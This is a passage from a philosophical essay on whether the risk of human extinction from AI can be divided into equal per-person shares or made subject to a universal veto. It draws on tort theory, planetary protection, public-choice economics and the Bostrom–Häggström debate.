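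The treaty included neither a veto nor COSPAR's numbers. Tennen describes the numbers as scientific self-regulation without the force of law. IDA, an American research organisation, notes that following COSPAR's policy is still an accepted way to comply with Article IX but not a legal requirement.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

COSPAR had to satisfy very few states. Two of them held 88 percent of the permitted probability, and their governments ran the missions themselves. But private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so a government would have to divide its share among competing firms. Other countries also know when a rocket leaves for Mars, even if they can't check whether it was sterilised. A dangerous training run can take place in an ordinary data centre without anyone abroad noticing.

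A more important difference is what people stood to lose. If a Soviet lander had contaminated Mars, a farmer in Malawi might never have learned whether life had begun independently on that planet. That would have been a real loss, but she would have gone on living as before, so it was reasonable for a few scientists to set the limit without asking her. That reason doesn't apply to a limit on the chance that AI will kill her and everyone else.

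COSPAR accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planet such as Mars with bacteria over about 20 years. Over the same period, the hypothetical AI limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would permit about a 2 in 1,000 chance of human extinction, which is about twice as high.

A returning spacecraft might endanger people on Earth by bringing back a harmful organism, but COSPAR's national shares covered only the contamination of other planets. To protect Earth, NASA isolated the returning Apollo astronauts and their lunar samples. Hall describes a plan to hold Martian samples in orbit and bring them down only if tests found no sign of life. Neither precaution gave countries shares of the risk to Earth.

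## Whether people can hold equal permissions to endanger one another

COSPAR's shares limited the danger to another planet, whereas a share of AI risk would permit its holder to endanger other people. The comparison with carbon budgets does little to justify that permission, because everyone needs to emit carbon but not to impose a risk of catastrophe. A defender of equal risk shares can appeal to everyday risks instead of natural resources. People endanger one another by driving, cooking with gas and keeping dogs, and most think this is fair if everyone may do it on the same terms.

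### Fair terms for mutual danger

Charles Fried (1970), in *An Anatomy of Values*, describes a "risk pool". People who live together create a common stock of risks that they may impose on one another, and each of them may draw on it for ends that are serious enough. On this view, a man rushing his daughter to hospital may drive faster than a man late for a football match, because his reason is better. The pool holds only permissions, unlike an insurer's pool, which holds money to cover losses. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, traces Fried's account to the social contract tradition and its ideals of equal freedom and mutual benefit.

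Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) applied a similar idea to tort law, which decides when a person who injures another must pay. His test is whether the risk is reciprocal, meaning that people impose roughly as much risk on others as others impose on them. Two pilots in the same airspace put each other in equal danger, so if they collide, neither has to pay merely because he was flying. A family living under the flight path puts no pilot in danger, so if a plane crashes into their house, the plane's owner must pay even if nobody was careless.

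Fletcher based the test on people's right "to enjoy roughly the same degree of security", which Hurd (2003) quotes in her critique of him, *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*. People who endanger others as much as others endanger them have given up some security to do something risky, and they can't complain when an accident follows. Fletcher (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, later called this reasoning Kantian and contrasted it with the utilitarian approach of weighing a risk's harms against its benefits.

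Fletcher's theory is about when courts should make someone pay for an accident, which is a separate question from what risks people may take. The law professor Barbara Fried (2012) argues in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* that philosophers often confuse the two. Anyone who uses Fletcher to defend risk shares must therefore also assume that if equal and mutual risks give victims no claim to compensation, they give nobody a reason to object beforehand. That assumption isn't always true. Two neighbours who fire rockets over each other's roofs every weekend may owe each other nothing for a burnt shed, but either could reasonably want the rockets banned.

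The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that this right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair practice of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed. A woman who never drives faces danger from cars, but she eats food that lorries deliver and can call an ambulance. If traffic laws protect her as well as they protect drivers, she may have no complaint, even though she endangers nobody in return. Under Fletcher's test, the danger to her would still be nonreciprocal.

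### Why equal shares balance

Equal shares of AI risk would pass Fletcher's test exactly if everyone used them. Let *L* be the risk limit and *N* the number of people, and suppose that the separate risks are small and independent, so that they very nearly add up. Each person creates a risk of *L*/*N* that everyone will die. On average, the number of deaths she causes is

*N* × *L*/*N* = *L*.

She also faces *N* risks of this size, counting her own, so her chance of dying is

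*N* × *L*/*N* = *L*.

Under the hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, each person would cause an average of 0.0001 deaths a year and face a 0.0001 chance of dying each year.

No other division balances for everyone. Suppose one person creates a risk *r* out of the total *L*. She imposes an average of (*N* − 1)*r* deaths on other people, and they impose a chance of death of *L* − *r* on her. These are equal only if

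(*N* − 1)*r* = *L* − *r*, and therefore *r* = *L*/*N*.

This is a better argument for equality than most climate ethicists have given for equal carbon shares, because it doesn't require assuming that anyone owns the danger or that equality is the obvious default. It also gives a reason to divide this permission separately from money, since the danger a person may impose on others has to be balanced by the danger they may impose in return.

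The calculation works for any limit, though. If the limit were 1 in 100, each person would impose an average of 0.01 deaths and face a 0.01 chance of dying, and the risks would be just as reciprocal. Some other criterion has to set the total. Charles Fried would ask whether people's ends were serious enough to justify the risk, and Hansson would ask whether everyone gained.

Hurd doubts that anyone can compare risks in this way. Suppose one man keeps an ocelot, a wild cat, and his neighbour hangs heavy safes above the pavement. The risks they impose may look similar if we compare dangers from above, since ocelots pounce, but very different if we compare animal bites. Hurd sees no principled way to choose between these comparisons. This is a serious problem for Fletcher's view, but a much smaller one for comparing risks of extinction from AI, because every AI project threatens the same people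 with the same harm and only the probabilities differ.

She also argues that a risk is only a judgement made with limited knowledge. If physical laws determine everything, a bullet that misses never had any chance of hitting. Any comparison of risks must therefore rely on what a particular person knows, and it seems unfair to condemn someone on the basis of knowledge he didn't have. For example, an AI developer might put the risk of its project at 1 in a million while an outside expert puts it at 1 in 1,000. A regulator could deal with the unfairness by naming an assessor and publishing the assessor's estimate before the project begins, so that the developer knows which figure counts, though the estimate might still be wrong.

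### When only a few people use their shares

Equal permissions to endanger one another balance out only if people use them, and very few could. A farmer in Malawi can't train an advanced AI system, and neither can most Californians. About a quarter of the world's people are children under 15, who would face the danger without being able to use their shares for any purpose of their own.

The table shows what happens if a smaller group uses the whole of the invented limit, with the risk divided equally within the group.

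| People who create the risk | Average deaths each of them imposes per year | Each person's yearly chance of dying |
|---|---|---|
| All 8.2 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 820 million | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 820 | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last row, each of the thousand imposes about eight million times as much risk as she bears, and everyone else imposes none. Leaving shares unused would make people safer but wouldn't restore the balance. If one developer used a small part of the limit and nobody else used any, that developer would still endanger people who imposed no risk in return.

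Two AI companies may endanger each other as Fletcher's pilots do, but the farmer is like the family in the house. Giving her a risk share is like giving the family a licence to fly without a plane. The family still doesn't endanger any pilots, so the risk remains nonreciprocal on Fletcher's test, which depends on what people actually do, whatever they are permitted to do.

Fletcher excuses some nonreciprocal risks, but AI companies would find it hard to use his excuses. One is compulsion, as when a taxi driver jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman. A company that cuts its safety research because a rival is catching up has months to consider alternatives, and it usually fears losing business. The other excuse is unavoidable ignorance, as when a dog's owner had no reason to know it was vicious. Companies that publish policies on preventing AI catastrophes can hardly claim to be unaware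 of the risk.

A defender of equal shares could say that equal permissions are fair even if few people use them, because everyone else can sell theirs. The farmer would then take part in the practice by being paid for her share, which might satisfy Hansson's condition.

Whether the farmer gained would depend on the price of her share. Suppose people would want an average of $100 a year, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. The sale of all the shares would then have to raise $820 billion a year to leave the average person no worse off, unless that person also gained from AI in other ways. But the farmer's own share accounts for only one part in 8.2 billion of the danger she faces, so if she wanted $100 for the whole risk, she would have reason to sell her share for about a millionth of a cent. Everyone else is in the same position, so the price would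 depend on how much developers were willing to pay, and it might be far too low to make up for the danger.

Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice in the Tort Law of Accidents*, argues that people need some freedom to impose risks to pursue their aims, and enough security to live long enough to achieve them. He argues that, in fairness, those who gain from a risky activity should also bear its burdens, ideally in proportion to their gains. Everyone would bear the same risk of extinction, so Keating's principle seems to require that everyone gain equally from the AI projects that create it. Equal payments would come closer to this than equal permissions that most people couldn't use.

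Keating also observes that reciprocity does little to explain why large enterprises should pay for the accidents they cause. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said in 1897 that tort law came from a time of "isolated, ungeneralized wrongs", whereas the courts now dealt mainly with railways and factories. AI development is more like a railway than like two neighbours with dogs, because its risks come from planned commercial activity and most of the people it endangers have no similar activity of their own.

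### Driving and extinction

Driving is the usual example of people fairly endangering one another. Critics can object that the risks of driving, unlike a risk of extinction, are small, ordinary and insurable.

The size of the risk is the weakest part of the objection. An American's chance of dying on the road is roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, about the same as her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe under the hypothetical limit. If she accepts the road risk, she can't reject the AI risk merely because it is too high.

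But Saner (1982), in *Imposed Risk Controversies*, doesn't count the risks of using a road as imposed, because people accept them when they choose to use it. He proposes much stricter limits for imposed risks of serious injury. A person could stop a neighbour's activity if her chance of serious injury from it was about 1 in 100,000 or more each year. The two sides should compromise at around 1 in a million, and she would have no remedy at 1 in 10 million or less. By this standard, the invented AI limit is ten times the level at which the farmer could object.

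On Saner's numbers, a regulator also couldn't judge risk shares one at a time. One person's share, 1.2 in 100 trillion, is far below the level he considers trivial. About 8.2 million people would have to pool their shares to reach 1 in 10 million. A regulator who tested each share separately would approve all 8.2 billion of them and so permit a total risk that Saner would let anyone stop.

A more important difference is that driving is ordinary. Barbara Fried cites the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who would judge a risk partly by whether the activity that creates it is an "ordinary and important part of people's lives". Using AI may well become one, but training a system that might kill everyone is specialised work. Almost every household gains directly from road traffic, so it is easier to believe that people share the benefits of driving as well as the danger.

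Insurance works for driving because accidents happen to different people at different times. Among 10,000 drivers who each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, about one dies per year on average, and the others can support that driver's family. Extinction would kill everyone at once, so an insurance fund could never compensate anyone for it.

A defender of equal permissions can answer that imposing a danger may be fair even if the danger can't be insured. Suppose ten explorers share one tent in the Antarctic, and a fire would kill them all. It seems fair to let each of them light the stove equally often, even if no company will insure them. So the fact that everyone would die together doesn't rule out equal permissions. However, the explorers chose to join the expedition, and each of them needs the stove to stay alive. Most people never chose to live with a risk of AI catastrophe,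 and nobody needs to create one.

### Equal permission to do wrong

Suppose a town lets each of its thousand adults drive home drunk one night a year. The adults impose equal risks on one another, but the permission is plainly wrong. Hurd mentions a milder case, speeding on Californian freeways, when she explains Fletcher's theory. So many people speed there that his test may count the risks as reciprocal, even if speeding does more harm than good. She says Fletcher knows that his test can give a different result from a comparison of harms and benefits.

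Charles Fried's risk pool wouldn't permit the drunk driving, because getting home without calling a taxi isn't a serious enough end. Hansson can say that the town's practice doesn't benefit the people it endangers. Fletcher's reciprocity helps less, because it only rules out unequal freedom to endanger others. The townspeople have equal freedom, but they can still complain that everyone has too much.

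The balance calculation therefore shows only that equal shares would treat people evenly if the total risk were justified and everyone could use the permission. It can't show that developing dangerous AI is more like driving an ambulance than driving home drunk. An AI company might point to medicines that would save many lives, which would be a serious purpose, but a slightly better advertising system would not be one, however equally people shared the right to build it.

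### Rights against risk

Barbara Fried doubts that a right against risk can tell people which risks to take. Almost everything people do creates some risk for others. If the right forbids all such risks, people can do almost nothing, and if it forbids only some, they need another standard to tell the bad risks from the good. She thinks this standard usually turns out to be a comparison of total costs and benefits, even when philosophers present it as a right. One of her examples is Charles Fried's later formula, from 1978, in which whether a risk is "undue" depends on the good it may achieve and on the likelihood and size of the harm.

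McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends a right that others not impose risks of harm on us, and argues that people can sometimes infringe it without acting wrongly. A man who will die without his neighbour's medicine may take some while she is away on holiday, but he infringes her right and owes her compensation. Likewise, a person may impose a risk if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person at risk. A little good is enough to justify ordinary driving. Speeding normally can't be justified, but it can be if the passenger needs urgent treatment. McCarthy allows that some burdens may be too great for any amount of good to outweigh.

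McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 10 percent chance of a harm of 10 units is as bad as a certain harm of 1 unit. This helps in judging tiny risks to many people. In his example, Smith wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. Dumping it in a pond would give one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, while pouring it into a river would give a million people a 1 in a million chance each. On average, using the pond would cause 0.00001 deaths and using the river would cause one. McCarthy thinks that if the saving doesn't justify using the pond, it doesn't justify using the river.

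On this reasoning, an individual risk share isn't trivial. A 1.2 in 100 trillion chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to about 0.0001 expected deaths, ten times the figure for Smith's pond. A developer that used a tenth of the invented limit would impose a risk equal to 82,000 expected deaths a year. McCarthy's theory would permit its project only if it did a great deal of good, probably much more than enough to balance those deaths. This may still understate the loss, since the theory counts extinction as 8.2 billion burdens on living people and leaves out the generations who would never be born.

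Barbara Fried could reply that McCarthy is using cost-benefit analysis under another name. That would be partly unfair, because he requires more than total benefits that exceed total costs. The good must sufficiently outweigh the burden, and he suggests that perhaps at least one person must gain more than the person at risk loses. But he admits he can't say how much good is enough, so a regulator can't use his right against risk to decide whether to set the AI limit at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

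The division into equal shares is easier to defend than the total amount of risk. Cost-benefit analysis would favour giving each permission to whoever could do the most good with it. If people received equal shares and could sell them, the same developers might end up with the permissions, but everyone would first have received a share of their value. Barbara Fried's objection therefore does not rule out equal shares as a way to distribute the gains from a risk that society has already decided to allow.

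### Risks that never cause harm

Hurd goes further than Barbara Fried and denies that imposing a risk wrongs anyone unless it causes harm. If a woman walks under a hanging safe without noticing it, and the safe doesn't fall, her life is no worse for it. Hurd accepts that the criminal law may punish dangerous conduct, but says that tort liability should require an injury.

Applied to extinction, this would mean that no survivor ever had a claim. Barbara Fried has a good answer, although she isn't defending rights against risk. Imposing a risk and causing a harm are the same conduct seen at different times, and people have to decide how to act using only what they know beforehand. Someone who fires a gun at a sleeping man and misses has done something wrong even if the man sleeps through it.

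Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is risk a harm?* that exposure to risk is itself a harm, because keeping one's exposure low is part of a person's basic welfare. She also argues that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, which could help AI developers. If the farmer is harmed now because AI might kill her, she also benefits now because AI might cure a disease she will get later. Hansson's condition would then require comparing the two chances, and the farmer might not benefit on balance if she probably couldn't afford the cure.

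McCarthy thinks that people who impose risks should usually compensate others only if harm occurs. A guarantee of full compensation makes up for the risk because it leaves the person at risk no worse off whatever happens. Compensating only after harm is also cheaper than paying in advance. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, paying in advance would require ten thousand times as many payments in the long run, as well as an estimate of the probability.

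The guarantee is worthless against extinction, so AI developers would have to pay in advance. Hurd describes such a scheme as the logical result of Fletcher's theory. People who imposed more risk than they faced would pay into a fund, and people who faced more than they imposed would draw from it. She thinks it would be unworkable, because officials would have to add up the risks from every dog, pond, tractor and unlit staircase. A scheme limited to the risk of extinction from AI would be much simpler, since only a few companies would pay and everyone else would receive the same amount. Officials could also base the payments on the danger people faced instead of on what developers would pay for shares, but they would still need to estimate each company's risk.

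## Whether each person exposed should have a veto

Payment in advance would not let the farmer in Malawi refuse the danger. The unanimity rule would, because nobody could run an AI project that might cause human extinction without the consent of everyone exposed to it.

The argument for the rule has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody may stake another person's life without her consent.
2. A project that might cause extinction stakes every life.
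3. People who refuse can't get out of the way beforehand, and nobody can compensate them afterwards.
4. So such a project is permissible only if everyone agrees to it.

The first premise is most familiar from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that the Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, called the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Under the code, researchers couldn't justify experimenting on unwilling people by showing that the experiment would probably benefit them.

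The third premise explains why majority agreement isn't enough. If one passenger in Häggström's taxi could get out before the drawbridge, the driver would need permission only from those who stayed. Nobody can escape human extinction, so an objection protects the objector only if it stops the project.

Taken literally, the first premise would also forbid driving. Supporters of a veto can exempt driving because pedestrians benefit from road traffic and can claim damages if injured. They can then apply the premise strictly only where those two justifications are missing or weak.

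### Rights that others must buy and rights that others may take

A distinction drawn by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed helps to describe what a veto would add. Their 1972 paper, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, separates the question of who holds a right from the question of how the law protects it. *Who Owns What?* quotes an example in which the law gives a resident a right to clean air. Under a property rule, a polluter must get her agreement first, at whatever price she asks. Under a liability rule, he may pollute without asking, but must pay her an amount that a court sets. If her right were inalienable, she couldn't sell it, just as nobody may sell herself into slavery.

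The unanimity rule gives everyone a right not to face a risk of extinction from AI and protects it with a property rule, so developers need each person's consent. A liability rule would let developers go ahead without consent if they paid compensation. They would have to pay in advance, and an official would have to set the amount for people who had never agreed to sell their right. If the right were inalienable, the project would be forbidden even if all 8.2 billion people wanted it.

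Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* summarises the usual test for choosing between property and liability rules. Property rules work best when bargaining is easy and outsiders can't easily tell what a right is worth to its holder. Liability rules work best when bargaining is hard and the value is clearer. The test gives no clear answer for AI, because people value their safety very differently, which favours a property rule, but a developer would have to bargain with the whole world, which favours a liability rule.

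### What unanimity protects and what it costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the standard account of what people gain and lose by requiring more people to agree to a decision. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that Buchanan modelled politics on the market, where an exchange goes ahead only if everyone involved agrees to it. The political equivalent is unanimity. Under any weaker rule, some people can impose burdens on others without their consent.

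Buchanan and Tullock divide the costs of a voting rule into two kinds. External costs are those a person expects to suffer when others make decisions against her wishes. They fall as the required number of votes rises, and in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they conclude that these costs are lowest when everyone must agree. A rational person would always want unanimity if reaching agreement cost nothing, but decision costs, such as the time people spend bargaining, rise with the number who must agree. If only decision costs mattered, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule, as they point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

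Suppose the 100 villagers below the dam are choosing a rule for approving new drilling. The table gives invented costs, in coins, for each villager.

| Votes needed | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 51 | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| 75 | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| 90 | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The villagers should require 75 votes. If bad decisions did ten times as much harm, external costs would rise tenfold and the best of these rules would be 90 votes, at a total cost of 600 coins per villager. If they did a hundred times as much harm, the best rule would be unanimity, which would cost each villager 1,000 coins, while even the 90-vote rule would cost 4,200.

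This reasoning supports a veto over AI risk more strongly than one over ordinary policies, since few decisions could harm a person more than one that kills her and everyone she knows. But reaching agreement would also take far more time and effort among 8.2 billion people than in a village, so the theory alone doesn't settle whether everyone should have a veto.

It does count against the way companies now make these decisions. A chief executive who decides alone to release a dangerous model has very low decision costs, and the external costs fall on everyone else. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to choose for humanity, and think these leaders' careers and public statements suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

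Buchanan also accepted that people could reasonably choose a weaker rule, such as a two-thirds majority. A villager might agree to be outvoted about roads and schools because she expects to win as often as she loses. That reason is much weaker for a risk of extinction, because she won't get another vote if the majority is wrong.

### One refusal in a billion

Suppose that each of the 8.2 billion people alive has only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing a project, independently of the others. The expected number of refusals is 8.2, and the chance that nobody refuses is

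(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(8.2 × 10⁹) ≈ *e*^(−8.2) ≈ 1 in 3,600.

Requiring unanimous consent can work in a village but not across the whole world, even if almost everyone is willing to agree. For a developer to have an even chance of getting everyone in the world to agree, each person's chance of refusing would have to be below about 1 in 12 billion. In a village of 100, the chance that nobody refuses is 37 percent even when each villager has a 1 percent chance of refusing.

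Real decisions aren't independent, because a convincing safety test might lead many people to consent at once. But everyone would still have to consent, including people who distrust all tests and people who have never heard of the project, and one person could block it by ticking the wrong box.

Many people can't consent, including small children and people in comas or with advanced dementia. Parents may agree to an operation for a sick child because it is meant to help her. It's less clear that they may accept a risk to her life for a project that mainly benefits other people. About four babies are born every second, so if everyone alive while the danger lasted had a veto, a unanimous agreement would be out of date almost immediately.

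Consent is also supposed to be informed. A surgeon can tell a patient roughly how many people die during a given operation. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity or permanently disempower it. The lowest, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is less than 0.01 percent, and the highest, from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more than 95 percent. Anyone explaining the risk to the farmer in Malawi would first have to choose which experts to believe.

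In practice, then, a universal veto is a ban. Its supporters may not mind, since they think any project that risks everyone's life should be banned. But then they could defend the ban directly, without asking anyone for consent, and they would have to explain why it should continue if almost everyone wanted to end it.

### Hansson's dilemma

Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, discusses applying a medical idea of consent outside medicine. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing the surgeon from treating others, but a person who objects to a new airport usually can't avoid the noise and danger unless she stops the airport for everybody.

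Giving everyone exposed a veto would stop large projects and the progress they bring, but without a veto, some people would face risks they never accepted. Häggström reports that Hansson thinks "informed consent" is the wrong name for a procedure without a veto, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Häggström also cites Wong's 2016 discussion of consent to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. He thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to releasing a superhuman AI system, since either could greatly affect almost everyone. Suppose a group of countries plans to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere. An Indian farmer who fears that this will weaken the monsoon can't opt out of the spraying. But if she vetoes it, Tuvaluans whose islands are flooding will have to live with warming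 they didn't agree to.

Supporters of a veto can avoid half of the dilemma by limiting the veto to risks of extinction. People could still build airports, vaccine factories and most AI systems without everyone's consent, so Hansson's objection that vetoes would stop progress is much weaker against this narrower veto than against a veto on large projects in general.

The limited veto would still have to apply only above a minimum level of risk, because almost any act might start a chain of events that ends in disaster. Häggström notes that a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He thinks crossing a street has more than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of causing a global catastrophe, and nobody should have to ask 8.2 billion people for permission to do that.

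Suppose people could veto only risks above a minimum of 1 in 10 million a year, the level at which Saner would give a person no remedy. If the minimum applied to the total risk from all projects, developers could together create that much risk without asking anyone. That total is a thousandth of the invented limit of 1 in 10,000. Countries could divide it equally per person, with India getting about 1 in 56 million and the United States about 1 in 250 million. Equal shares are therefore compatible with a veto, but only for a very small total risk, and people would still have to agree on the minimum.

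Häggström says in *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that requiring everyone's consent is "tantamount to a blanket prohibition", which even he might find excessive. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This develops his 2025 conclusion that AI companies need democratic consent, partly because their plans would transform jobs and society even if nobody died. But if 60 percent of the world voted in favour, about 3.3 billion people would still have to face a danger they had not accepted. A majority vote may be the best available substitute for everyone's consent, but relying on one means giving up the first premise of the argument for unanimity.

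### The most cautious person sets the limit

A veto would also decide how large the risk limit could be. Let *t*₁ to *t*ₙ be the highest risks that each of *n* people would accept. Under the unanimity rule, the limit is

*L* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

If each person had a veto and one person would accept no risk, the limit would be zero, even if everyone else would accept a 1 percent risk. Everyone would have the same power to refuse, but only the most cautious person's view would affect the result.

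People differ enormously in how much risk they would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defines his "Faust parameter" as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says it "might be as high as 0.02", or 2 percent. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. His separate estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction was also around 2 percent.

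At the other extreme, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people should accept no increase in the risk of extinction. It makes exceptions for AI that lowers the total risk of extinction and for cases where the alternative is worse than extinction. Like Häggström's warning about one release after another, it argues that accepted risks accumulate until extinction is nearly certain. This argument isn't sound as it stands, because repeated risks don't make extinction nearly certain if they shrink fast enough. If the first risk were 1 in 10,000 and each later one were half the one before, the total would never exceed 2 in 10,000. But under the unanimity rule, a refusal blocks the risk whether or not the reasons for it are good.

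Economic models also give very different answers. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for the faster growth that advanced AI might bring. They measure the value of consuming *C* times the minimum needed for survival as

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where θ is aversion to risk, and they count death as zero. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of *C*. When θ is above 1, *u* can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), so even unlimited wealth has limited value.

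A simple case shows how much depends on θ. Suppose that people now consume ten times the minimum, and that AI will either raise this to a thousand times or kill everyone. A planner facing this choice once, and looking only at consumption, should accept a risk of up to

*p* = 1 − *u*(10) / *u*(1,000).

The table applies this to the four values of θ that Growiec and Prettner consider.

| Aversion to risk (θ) | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
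|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 10% |

These percentages depend on the invented consumption levels and leave out everything that happens later. Growiec and Prettner compare whole futures instead, and prefer values of θ above 1 because most empirical estimates fall there. They conclude that a planner with such preferences might choose not to develop the technology unless the risk of extinction could be reduced to zero. They also warn that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of humanity's, since their children and grandchildren would usually outlive them but wouldn't survive extinction.

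Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts a dollar value on risk. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. By the same calculation, Aaronson's 2 percent risk would be worth accepting only if it brought the average American benefits worth about $200,000, and a risk at the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 only if it brought her $1,000 a year.

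Under a liability rule based on Jones's figure, officials could pay everyone $1,000 a year, a total of $8.2 trillion. But people in poorer countries can usually afford to spend less on safety, so if officials based compensation on what each person would pay to avoid the risk, the farmer in Malawi would receive much less than a Californian for the same chance of death. A veto avoids this inequality because anyone's refusal would stop a project, regardless of their income.

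### Hold-outs

Some people might be hold-outs, who delay agreement to get more money even though they would accept the risk for less. Suppose a developer expects a project to earn $1 trillion, and all 8.2 billion people would accept the danger for $100 each. Paying them would cost $820 billion and leave $180 billion. If everyone else had already agreed, the last person could demand nearly all of that $180 billion, and the developer would still do better by paying her than by abandoning the project.

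Everyone has the same reason to be the last to agree. If each person asks for $122 instead of $100, the total comes to slightly more than $1 trillion, and the project fails even though nobody was especially greedy. Hold-outs could also demand things other than money. The owner of one AI company could veto every rival's project, and a head of state could ask for an end to sanctions.

A liability rule prevents people from holding out for a higher price. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) explains that under such a rule, someone who values a right more than its holder does can compel its transfer and pay damages, without negotiating. But a compulsory sale treats sincere objectors the same as hold-outs. A woman who would refuse any sum because she wants her children to grow up would receive $100 in damages and lose her veto.

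Governments could instead let people keep their vetoes but forbid individual bargaining. The developer would offer everyone the same payment, which each person could accept or refuse. People would have much less reason to hold out, since nobody could get a higher payment for herself alone. But some people would still refuse sincerely, and with billions of people, those refusals would probably block the project even if nobody held out for more money. Hold-outs are therefore a smaller problem for a worldwide veto than they first appear.

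### When refusing costs lives

The argument for unanimity assumes that refusal is safe. Bostrom disputes this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might prevent most of those deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

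Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so *x* could be as high as 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

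The 97 percent figure shows only when a gamble raises average life expectancy, and most people care about more than the average. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. His later models account for such caution, and for the chance that AI will become safer if people wait. In these models, it is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, though the delay is longer when the danger is high and safety research is slow. He also says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

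Even so, his argument creates a serious problem for a veto. A 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 820,000 deaths on average, about as many as now occur in five days. If an AI project with that risk could end disease and ageing, and nothing safer could, then a single refusal that blocked it for a year would lead to about 62 million deaths.

The people who lost most from the delay would often be badly off already. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait and less to lose. A healthy student could therefore use her veto to block a treatment that an 80-year-old urgently wanted. On Bostrom's assumptions, even the farmer in Malawi might have more reason than the Californian engineer to accept the risk, provided the farmer could get the treatment.

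Häggström replies that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader similarly objects that surgeons consult their patients, whereas Bostrom's calculation leaves out what the patient wants, such as happy lives for her children or a world she can understand. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences, but answers that concern for one's children favours waiting while concern for one's elderly parents favours hurrying. He adds that his approach may be only one part of a more complete moral view.

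The comparison with surgery supports each side less than it first seems to. A competent patient may refuse an operation even if it would save her life, which supports Häggström. But she may not refuse on behalf of other patients, and a veto over AI would let one person refuse for everyone, because superintelligence would be imposed on all 8.2 billion people or on none of them.

Supporters of a veto can say that imposing a danger is worse than failing to remove one. If a dying man could be cured only by an experiment that might kill his neighbour, he would have to ask her first, and if she refused, she wouldn't have killed him. By the same reasoning, someone who objects to AI has a stronger claim than the people who want its benefits. That seems right when one life is at stake on each side, but much less convincing when the risk to the objector is 1 in 10,000 and her refusal would let 62 million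 people die. Her objection should then count heavily, but she shouldn't have a veto.

How often this case would arise depends on whether dangerous AI is the only way to save those lives. Another reader in the LessWrong discussion complains that Bostrom gives too little attention to medical research that doesn't need superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but notes that progress has been slow. Others object that his calculation ignores the possibility that AI could leave people in permanent servitude, which they consider worse than death. So the status quo objection defeats an absolute veto but gives much less support to any actual AI project, because its developers would have to show that their system would save lives and that safer methods wouldn't.

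Refusing AI may also leave other extinction risks in place. Aaronson thought that AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. If he is right, a project might endanger everyone and still lower the total risk. A reasonable veto would apply only to projects that raise the total risk, but then people would have to agree on the chances of nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as on the dangers of AI.

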